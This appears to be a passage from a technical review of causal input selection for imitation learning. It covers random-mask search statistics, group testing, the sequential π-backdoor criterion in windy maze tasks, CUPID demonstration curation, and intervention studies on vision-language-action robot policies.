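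With uniformly random masks, about N/2 of N episodes include a given input and N/2 do not. Once the regression has accounted for the other inputs, the weight is the difference between two averages, and the variance of each average is σ² divided by N/2:

```
variance of a weight  ≈  σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)  =  4σ²/N
standard error        ≈  2σ/√N
```

With σ = 20 and N = 64, the standard error is 5, so an effect of 10 on the return is two standard errors from zero. The formula does not include n, the number of inputs, because every episode helps estimate all the weights.

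The approximation requires N to be much larger than n. With 30 inputs and 64 random masks, some inputs will often appear together by chance, and the standard error will be about 7. Bringing the error back to 5 takes about 96 episodes. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose 64 masks in which every pair of inputs appears equally often in all four combinations of kept and masked. One way is to give each input a different nonzero six-digit binary number, give each episode a different six-digit binary number, and keep an input in an episode when the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd.

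A gap of two standard errors is small when there are 30 inputs to judge. Suppose only three of them matter, each with a weight of 10, and the experimenter keeps every input whose estimated weight is above 5. With a standard error of 5, each useful input has a 16 per cent chance of being dropped and each useless one has the same chance of being kept, so about four of the 27 useless inputs will stay in the mask. Quadrupling the episodes to 256 halves the standard error and reduces both error rates to about 2 per cent. The rule de Haan and colleagues use, which keeps every input with a positive estimated weight, would keep about half of the useless inputs however many episodes the experimenter ran, because the estimate of a zero weight is as likely to be positive as negative.

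Departures from the linear model act like extra noise when the masks are random. In the earlier example with eight masks, the linear scores differed from the returns by a root mean square of about 15 points. Combined with σ = 20, this makes the effective noise 25, which raises the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 5 from 64 to 100.

### Testing inputs singly or in groups

The obvious alternative is to run the policy with every input visible, then hide one input at a time and compare the average returns. For 30 inputs this takes 31 masks. The difference between two averages of m episodes has variance 2σ²/m, so a standard error of 5 requires 32 episodes per mask, or 992 in total. Running the full mask more often than the others reduces this to about 670. Random masks need far fewer episodes because each episode is used in more than one comparison.

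Single tests can also give the wrong answer when inputs duplicate each other. If two sensors both detect pedestrians, hiding either one alone makes no difference, so the experimenter would conclude that neither matters. Random masks sometimes hide both, which gives each sensor a positive weight. An advantage of single tests is that they measure each input's effect when the policy has all the other inputs, so they do not average over masks that nobody would use.

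Group testing does better than single tests when few of many inputs matter and the answers are free of noise. It suits questions to an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation:

1. Start from one situation and change all 30 inputs at once. If the expert's action stays the same, stop.
2. If the action changes, ask about the situation with only the first 15 inputs changed. If the action has already changed there, the responsible input is among the first 15. Otherwise it is among the last 15.
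3. Keep halving in this way. After at most five questions, the experimenter has two situations that differ in one input and lead to different actions, so that input is a cause.
4. Return that input to its original value, leave it alone, and repeat the procedure with the rest.

With 30 inputs and three causes, this method takes at most 20 questions, including one about the starting situation, while changing one input at a time takes 31. With 1,000 inputs and three causes, it takes at most 35 questions instead of 1,001.

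If the expert is consistent, each cause the procedure finds is certain, but the procedure may stop before finding them all. It assumes that changing several causes together always changes the action. This is false for the driver with two warning lamps, because switching both leaves the action the same. The procedure can also miss an input that matters only in the presence of another input it has already set aside.

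Noise is a bigger problem. If the expert gives an unusual answer one time in ten, all 20 answers will be right only about one time in eight. When returns are noisy, testing a group takes as many episodes as testing a single input. At 32 episodes per mask, 20 masks would take 640 episodes, and about one comparison in six would still be wrong. Halving therefore works well for querying a consistent expert, but random masks are better when episode returns are noisy.

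### Should the search favour what looks best so far?

Drawing masks uniformly at random treats all inputs alike, regardless of earlier results. De Haan and colleagues try to save effort with two searches. In expert query, they ask the expert about states where the masked policies disagree. In policy execution, they draw masks with higher predicted returns more often.

Choosing states by disagreement saves many questions when informative states are rare. In the braking data, only one recorded frame in a hundred can show whether the pedestrian or the light causes the braking. Random questions would usually miss these frames, but the disagreement score picks them out.

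However, the score rates each state separately, so the highest-scoring states may all provide the same information. Suppose four masks are equally plausible and each leads to a definite action. Two successive video frames both separate masks 1 and 2 from masks 3 and 4, so each gives one bit. A third frame separates mask 1 from the rest and gives 0.81 bits. Asking about the two highest-scoring frames gives only one bit in total, because the second answer repeats the first. Asking about one of them and the third frame gives 1.5 bits. Greedy selection with the objective from Agrawal and colleagues would choose this second pair, because it counts only the information each question adds to the previous ones.

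Favouring masks with high returns has a different weakness, which follows from the variance formula. If the search keeps an input with probability p, the variance of its weight is

```
variance of a weight  ≈  σ² / (N × p × (1 − p))
```

This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 4σ²/N. As the search favors one answer more strongly, it needs more episodes to check that answer with the same precision, about five times as many at p = 0.95 as at p = 1/2.

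An unlucky start can make the search settle on a wrong mask. Suppose a policy's average return is 700 with a certain input and 600 without it, σ is 200, and the temperature τ is 10. The first episode with the input returns 400 and the first one without it returns 800. The weight is then −400, so the search stops using the input. As it runs more episodes without the input, their average falls towards 600 and the weight rises towards −200. But the probability of trying the input again is still only 1/(1 + e^(200/10)), or about one in 500 million. The search will keep the wrong mask indefinitely, although using the input would raise the average return by 100.

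The first episode with the input returns 500 or less about one time in six, and if the search then drops the input, the weight settles at −100 or below. At −100, the search would include the input again in about one episode in 22,000. With 64 episodes of uniform masks, by contrast, the input's true effect would be two standard errors above zero, whatever happened in the first few.

One simple precaution is to start with a batch of uniform masks, whose size the experimenter can calculate from the variance, 4σ²/N. Others are to set τ in proportion to the noise, or to keep every p between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the variance to about 11σ²/N.

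Good masks are worth favouring because episodes run with bad ones earn less reward. Uniform masks hide each input half of the time, so if three inputs are worth 10 points each, the average loss is 15 points per episode, or 960 points over 64 episodes. In bandit problems, where a learner has to earn reward while finding out which choice is best, this total loss is called regret. In a causal bandit, the choices are interventions on a causal graph.

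In *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm whose regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Running four times as many rounds therefore roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round. They assume that the learner knows the causal graph, and treat bandits with an unknown graph as a separate line of research.

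Mask search can meet their assumption by treating the mask entries as the variables and drawing an arrow from every entry to the return. If the linear model holds, their upper bound on regret grows as n√T, apart from logarithmic factors. But a learner can have low regret without finding the right mask. If the aim is reward, an input that adds only half a point to the return is hardly worth testing. Drawing every arrow in advance also gives no information about which inputs the expert used.

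### Working within practical limits

An expert has time to answer only a limited number of questions, and q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q masks. Twenty answers therefore cannot single out one of the roughly one billion masks for 30 inputs. They can be enough if the experimenter assumes that at most three inputs are causes, which leaves only 4,526 masks. Without that assumption, some inputs will remain undecided no matter how well the experimenter chooses the questions.

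An expert may also be available for only one session, with no time for analysis between questions. Halving is then impractical, because each question depends on the last answer. If there is exactly one cause, the experimenter can number the inputs from 1 to 30 in binary and prepare five questions, one for each binary place, each changing every input whose number has a 1 in that place. The answers give the binary digits of the cause's number. This fails with two causes, because inputs 1 and 2 together would give the same answers as input 3. A prepared set of random scenes can handle several causes but needs more questions.

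Some masks cannot be run on a real road because they would lead to unsafe actions, and de Haan and colleagues note that it may also be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach. The experimenter can still run these masks in a simulator, if it reproduces whatever makes the inputs useful. On a closed track, a safety driver can take over, and the experimenter can record each takeover as a penalty. The takeovers show which masks lead to dangerous situations, but not whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

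Another option is to keep the pedestrian in every mask, so that the car never drives without seeing people. The pedestrian's weight then merges with the linear model's constant b, and no number of episodes can separate the two. This is a small loss if nobody doubts that pedestrians matter, but a more serious one for an input whose role is uncertain, because the experiment can't show whether the policy needs it.

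Some inputs cannot be set, or can be set only together with others. Suppose an experimenter can change the distance to the car ahead, but a collision alarm sounds whenever the distance is short. If the driver brakes, they may be responding to the distance, the alarm or both. Comparing scenes with the same alarm state may not help, because a hidden factor such as rain could affect both the alarm and the driver. Eberhardt and colleagues use a graph of this form to show that randomising one variable at a time can fail to establish whether a direct effect exists. Setting the distance and the alarm independently in the same experiment would show whether the driver responds directly to the distance. If that is impossible, the experimenter can conclude only that the driver responds to at least one of them.

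An experimenter can sometimes influence an input without controlling it, which Eberhardt and colleagues call a soft intervention. For example, the driver of the car ahead could press the accelerator a little harder at random moments while still responding to traffic. If the experimenter measures these random nudges, they can serve as an instrument for estimating the effect of that car's speed on the expert. If the nudges also change the gap between the cars, the experimenter needs a second kind of nudge that changes speed and gap in a different proportion to separate their effects.

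Slow resets mainly limit experiments that need many episodes. If returning a robot to its starting position takes five minutes, the resets take more than five hours for 64 episodes, 21 hours for 256, and almost three and a half days for the 992 episodes of single tests. An experimenter who can question the expert needs few resets, because they can record many states in one run and ask about them afterwards. Slow resets also make random starting states, which Pfrommer and colleagues use, impractical.

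Without an expert, the robot can switch masks several times during an episode, so one reset is enough to test several masks. The experimenter then has to record rewards for each part of the episode, not just the total. These rewards can still show which inputs have immediate effects. Delayed effects are harder to assign, because the robot may drop a cup under one mask after gripping it poorly under the previous one. If delayed effects matter, each mask needs its own episode.

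## Do these methods work beyond small environments?

Researchers have checked the result of a mask search against known causes only in MountainCar and Hopper, which have 3 and 14 inputs. Tests with more inputs mostly measured whether the policy performed better, which can happen even when its mask is wrong.

| Test | Inputs | Possible masks | Did anyone check the mask against the true causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
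| MountainCar | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Hopper | 14 | 16,384 | Yes |
| Pong and Enduro | 30 | About 1 billion | No, although the pictures decoded from the Pong mask looked right |
| UpNDown | 50 | About 10¹⁵ | No |
| CartPole, random starts | 3 | 8 | Yes, the method hid the planted marker and kept the rest |
| Reacher, random starts | 12 | 4,096 | Only in part, because the encoding probably mixed the marker with other factors |
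| Causal-ACT | 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 | A number with 46,239 digits | No, although a script controlled the expert |

The random-start method used in CartPole and Reacher tests each input separately, so the number of masks does not limit it. Mask search has to choose among all the masks, and Chen and colleagues say that visiting every graph in a space as large as theirs is intractable.

The search can work even when there are many possible masks, because the linear model needs only one weight per input. It fails when nearly all random masks produce the same return, because the regression then has almost no variation to fit.

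### When nearly every mask fails

Suppose a task has 30 inputs, and a policy succeeds only if its mask keeps a particular k of them. The reward is 100 for success and 0 for failure. A uniform random mask keeps each input with probability 1/2, so it keeps all k with probability 2^−k. For k = 10, this happens on average in one episode out of 1,024.

The average effect of a needed input is the difference between the average return with it and without it:

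```
with the input:     100 × 2^−(k−1)    (the mask must also keep the other k − 1)
without the input:  0
average effect:     100 × 2^−(k−1)  =  100/512  ≈  0.2    for k = 10
```

The input adds the full 100 when the mask keeps the other nine inputs, which happens only once in 512 episodes, and otherwise makes no difference.

The return has a standard deviation σ of about 3.1 here, and the estimated effect of a useless input has a standard error of 2σ/√N after N episodes. An effect of 0.2 therefore takes about 4,100 episodes to reach two standard errors, and only about four of those episodes succeed. A search of 50 episodes would contain no successes 95 per cent of the time. Every weight would then stay at zero, and the code from de Haan and colleagues would return the mask that hides everything.

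Hopper has 11 true causes, so a uniformly random mask keeps all of them only once in 2,048 draws on average, yet the search succeeded within tens of episodes. This is presumably because the robot earns reward for every step it hops forward, so a policy that lacks one joint reading still earns some reward.

### When nearly every mask works

Image features can cause the opposite problem because many of them carry the same information. Suppose the policy needs ten factors of the scene and each appears in ten separate features, any one of which is enough. A random mask then keeps at least one feature for every factor 99 per cent of the time. But a single feature matters only if the mask hides its nine duplicates, so its average effect is again about 0.2. Detecting this effect would take about 41,000 episodes.

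This may be why Causal-ACT's policy often completed its task under a random mask.

With 50 episodes and 153,600 weights, the regression also has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. The usual choice, the solution with the smallest weights, gives each feature a weight based on whether it happened to be present in the better episodes. Two features that show the same cube were present in different episodes, so one could easily get a positive weight and the other a negative one. The final mask would then keep some features of every cube, including the irrelevant cubes.

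### Partial rewards, grouping and sampling

Partial rewards give the search something to fit before the first complete success. Chen and colleagues used them for the four stages of their cube task. Suppose the ten-input task also has four stages worth 25 points each. The first stage needs three inputs, the second needs three more, and the third and fourth need two more each. One mask in eight then earns a reward. Each first-stage input has an average effect of 7.3 points, which reaches two standard errors after about 33 episodes.

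If the masks stay uniform, finding the inputs for the last stage would take about 740,000 episodes, because their effect falls to 0.05 and the returns from the earlier stages add noise. The search therefore has to keep the first-stage inputs in every mask once it has found them, then do the same for each later stage. With this change, all four rounds together take just under 100 episodes.

However, someone has to define the stages, and researchers often choose imitation because a reward is hard to write down. Partial rewards also favour inputs that help with the rewarded stages, even if the expert did not use them.

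Grouping features by object reduces the number of inputs that must appear together. If the ten needed inputs are features of three objects, and the mask keeps or hides each object as a whole, one mask in eight keeps all ten. Each object then has an average effect of 25. In the scene with a red cube and six others, using one mask entry per object would give only 128 masks. Grouping requires a way to find each object's features in every frame, and it cannot separate a useful signal from a misleading one on the same object.

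The search could also keep each input with a probability p greater than one half. A mask would then contain all k needed inputs with probability pᵏ, which is 35 per cent when p = 0.9 and k = 10. The policy network would have to train on masks drawn the same way.

| Search for ten needed inputs | Share of masks that earn anything | Average effect of a needed input | Episodes to reach two standard errors |
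|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform masks, reward only for success | 1 in 1,024 | 0.2 | 4,100 |
| Four partial rewards | 1 in 8 | 7.3 for the first stage | 33 for the first stage |
| Inputs grouped into three objects | 1 in 8 | 25 for each object | 28 |
| Each input kept with probability 0.9 | About 1 in 3 | 39 | 67 |

Keeping more inputs helps less if some of them ruin the policy whenever the mask keeps them. With one such input, a mask succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1, or about once in 29 episodes. With ten such inputs, the probability is at most about one in a million for any value of p.

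Adaptive sampling can help a great deal after the first success. The successful mask keeps the ten needed inputs and about ten others, and the experimenter can try removing each of these inputs in turn. Without noise, this takes about 20 more episodes, but the first success still takes 1,024 episodes on average. Chen and colleagues leave more efficient graph sampling to future work.

### Long tasks with a known diagram

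Searching for a mask is unnecessary if the causal diagram is already known. Tagor and colleagues supplied the diagram, rather than discovering it, in simulated mazes with episodes of up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps, where the imitator receives 35 or 89 numbers at each step. This is the largest test of causal input selection described here in which the true diagram is known.

The ant maze is the windy one described earlier, where the imitator has a compass instead of the four-legged robot's true orientation. The compass misleads through this path:

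```
reward  ◄──  wind  ──►  compass  ◄──  orientation  ──►  expert's action
```

Wind and the robot's orientation both affect the compass, which makes it a collider. The two are unrelated until the compass reading is known. If the compass points east while the robot faces north, the wind is probably blowing. A policy that uses the compass therefore learns a link between the expert's actions and the wind. The sequential π-backdoor criterion excludes the compass and keeps readings such as position, joint angles and velocities.

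In the humanoid maze, a robot with 21 joints walks through earth tremors. The imitator cannot observe the velocity of the robot's centre of mass, and has a vibration sensor that the tremors disturb.

Applying the criterion to all 2,000 steps took 4.1 hours, and the sets of inputs it selects grow with every step. Tagor and colleagues use a sliding window instead:

1. Build a short version of the task with k + 1 steps and take its causal diagram.
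2. Apply the criterion exactly to this diagram.
3. Record each selected input by how many steps before the action it occurred, and reuse the same pattern at every step of the full task.

They used k = 10 for the ant and k = 2 for the humanoid, which reduced the calculation to a few seconds. They prove that the window gives valid sets under two assumptions:

- **Bounded influence.** Everything relevant to a step occurred at most k steps earlier. This includes the direct causes of its variables, any variables connected to them through hidden causes, and the direct causes of those variables.
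- **Time-homogeneity.** The functions that produce the variables, and the causal links between them, are the same at every step.

Choosing the window length k takes more than measuring the longest arrow in the causal graph. In one counterexample, every arrow spans a single step, but a one-step window leaves open a path between action and reward that runs through an action two steps back. A slowly drifting environment or another agent's long-held intention could require a much longer window. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

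Tagor and colleagues compared four learning algorithms: behavioural cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. Each had a causal version that received only the selected inputs and an ordinary version that received all of them. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the imitator's own, while IQ-Learn infers a reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. Both trained in the simulator for up to two million steps.

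| Success rate (%) | Step limit | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 1,000 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 1,000 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 2,000 | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2,000 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

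The ant results are strong evidence that excluding the compass mattered, because all four ordinary versions failed completely in both mazes. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence, because even the expert rarely succeeded there and the imitators ran only 100 test episodes, with standard errors of up to 2.7 points.

Tagor and colleagues report that their methods reach about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. In the table, causal SQIL averages 93 per cent, but this falls to 86 per cent without the large humanoid maze. In that maze, it slightly outscored an expert that succeeded only 7 per cent of the time.

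A policy with the right inputs can still fail at a long task. Causal cloning's score fell from 77.9 per cent in the medium ant maze to 39.8 per cent in the large one. It followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations did not cover and could not recover.

Tagor and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding the robot's orientation breaks the full condition for matching the expert. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the success rates, although they do show that the selected inputs work well in these mazes.

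### Failures that training conditions conceal

During training, the wind had the same distribution as in the demonstrations, and the causal and ordinary versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned similar returns. The ordinary versions sometimes did better because the compass was useful under those winds. The causal versions had an advantage only when the wind changed.

Tagor and colleagues show the mechanism in a small example they solve exactly. A robot chooses between an exposed route, which works only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which works three quarters of the time in any weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the routes are equally good and the expert takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two thirds of the time. The imitator's compass shows which route the robot is facing, but the wind reverses the reading.

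| Success rate | Wind blows 1/4 of the time | Wind blows 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Best-fitting clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Best-fitting clone with the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

Each clone takes the route the expert most often took, given what the clone can observe. A clone without the compass always takes the sheltered route, while a clone with the compass follows the reading and often takes the exposed route when the wind is blowing.

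Even in this simple case, a mask search under the training wind would need about 410 episodes per mask for the gap between 0.750 and 0.688 to reach two standard errors.

The example also shows a limit of the reweighting that Spencer and colleagues proposed. Changing the weight of each recorded situation does not change which action the expert took most often in it, so the best-fitting clone follows the compass whatever the weights are. Tagor and colleagues prove this for a broad class of reweighting methods, but they note that causal selection does not help with states missing from the demonstrations.

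Excluding the compass lowers the success rate when the compass is mostly reliable. In the medium ant maze, Tagor and colleagues reduced the wind's effect on the compass to 15 per cent of its usual strength. Ordinary GAIL then succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time and causal GAIL 76.6 per cent. At 50 per cent strength, ordinary GAIL fell to 40.0 per cent and causal GAIL reached 83.4 per cent.

The researchers could supply a correct diagram because they had built the mazes. For tasks where nobody knows the diagram, Tagor and colleagues say that combining their method with causal discovery is an open problem.

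### Repairing the data instead of the inputs

An experimenter can also leave every input visible and change the demonstrations so that the nuisance stops predicting the action. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot arm that pulls a book from a shelf. The arm should pull horizontally if nothing is on top of the book and vertically if another book is. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour.

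The researchers tested the robot against the white background, which usually accompanied horizontal pulls. The original policy succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, which made that book fall.

CUPID scores each demonstration by its effect on the return:

1. Run the trained policy and record whether each episode succeeds (+1) or fails (−1).
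2. Estimate how giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would have changed the probability of each action in those episodes. An influence function does this from the network's gradients, without retraining.
3. Add up these influences, multiplied by +1 or −1 for the episode's result, and average over the episodes.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain the policy.

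A demonstration gets a low score if it makes the actions in failed episodes more likely. For the bookshelf, the low-scoring demonstrations were mainly horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers removed them, success rose from 44 to 84 per cent. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the 40-point increase has a standard error of about 12 points.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose 40 of the 50 horizontal pulls and 10 of the 50 vertical pulls have a white background. Given a white background, a policy that uses only the background would predict a horizontal pull with probability 0.8. Removing 30 of the white horizontal pulls lowers this to 0.5, so the white background no longer helps to predict the movement and the policy has to use the books. The dark background would still predict a vertical pull, but tests with a white background would not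 reveal this.

The method does not need an input that represents the background colour, and it scores demonstrations instead of choosing among 2ⁿ masks. In the real robot tasks, 25 episodes were enough to score datasets of 120 to 160 demonstrations. However, the method needs demonstrations that break the correlation between colour and movement. If every horizontal pull had a white background and every vertical pull a dark one, no selection of demonstrations could separate the two.

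In the bookshelf task, scoring by return also avoided a mistake made by a competing method, Demo-SCORE, which learned to distinguish states in failed episodes from states in successful ones. Agia and colleagues found that Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, although the policy was responding to the white background.

CUPID finds demonstrations that lower the return, but it does not identify what caused the expert's actions. In another task, a robot could slide or lift a bin to move it, and most demonstrations showed sliding. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding failed. The original policy never succeeded, but selecting demonstrations raised the success rate to between 84 and 88 per cent. Neither the inputs nor the experts' choice to slide the original bin had been at fault.

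### What large robot policies use

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They build on networks already trained on images and text. Even after extensive pretraining, they still need good demonstrations. The datasets that Agia and colleagues selected using small policies also improved π0, one of these large models, when it was fine-tuned on them.

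Several research groups have intervened on the inputs of such models. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) removed the instruction and tested the models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. All the models evaluated kept a high success rate because the scene alone was enough to indicate the usual task. When the instruction asked for something new in a familiar scene, the models tended to carry out the task they had learned there.

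The demonstrators presumably needed to know which task to perform. In the familiar scenes, hiding the instruction would barely lower the return, so a mask search might drop the instruction even though it identified the task. In large models too, therefore, the inputs that the policy uses, those that caused the demonstrator's actions and those that raise the return differ.

Small, unintended differences in how demonstrations are recorded can create such shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes policies that recognise a task from a shift in camera position, a change of background or the way someone set up the scene. When the visual cue conflicts with the instruction, the policy follows the cue. The researchers reduce this reliance on visual cues by removing task-specific ones during training.

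A policy can also use the instruction as a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) studies policies that link an instruction to where the target was in the demonstrations, and so may reach for the wrong place after someone moves it. Giving language more influence may not fix this, and hiding the instruction would not, because the robot needs it to know what to reach for. The paper's method works inside the network. It suppresses the direct route from instruction to movement and strengthens the route that uses the instruction to find the target in the image, which a mask over whole inputs cannot do.

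Comparing actions in identical states tests more cleanly what a policy uses. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) recorded a successful run of each model and returned to every point where the model had planned its next movements. At each point, it changed the instruction, for example by naming another visible object, and generated a new plan from the same images and initial random noise. Any difference between the plans must come from the instruction. The robot did not carry out the new plans, so this comparison does not show how the change would affect success.

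Other tests vary what they remove:

- In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), the researchers blur parts of the image, delete words or replace them with their opposites, and observe how the actions of a navigation policy change.
- In *VLA-Trace* (2026), they stop the part of the network that generates actions from reading the image or the instruction.
- In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), they estimate the effect of replacing internal signals with those from a run with an altered input, to find the layer where language begins to affect the action.

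All of these tests diagnose the trained policy. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to a claim about the expert. It applies many random masks to the image and scores each region by its effect on the policy's actions. The scores form a separate map for each analysed frame, so the method can follow a moving object, unlike Causal-ACT's fixed mask.

The paper divides the image into regions that are critical to the action, regions that support it, and nuisance regions, which show things that do not physically interact with the task. According to one of its propositions about the expert, the critical and supporting regions together contain everything needed to determine the best action. The researchers therefore treat any dependence on a nuisance region as an error.

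This definition does not establish what a particular demonstrator used. A person might line up the gripper with a mark on the wall. The mark never touches the object, but it still causes their movements. Masking the wall would show whether the policy uses the mark, but finding out whether the person used it would require an experiment on that person.

None of these interventions on large policies recovers the causes of the demonstrators' actions. These studies are a small sample of a fast-growing literature, so someone may have attempted this in another study.
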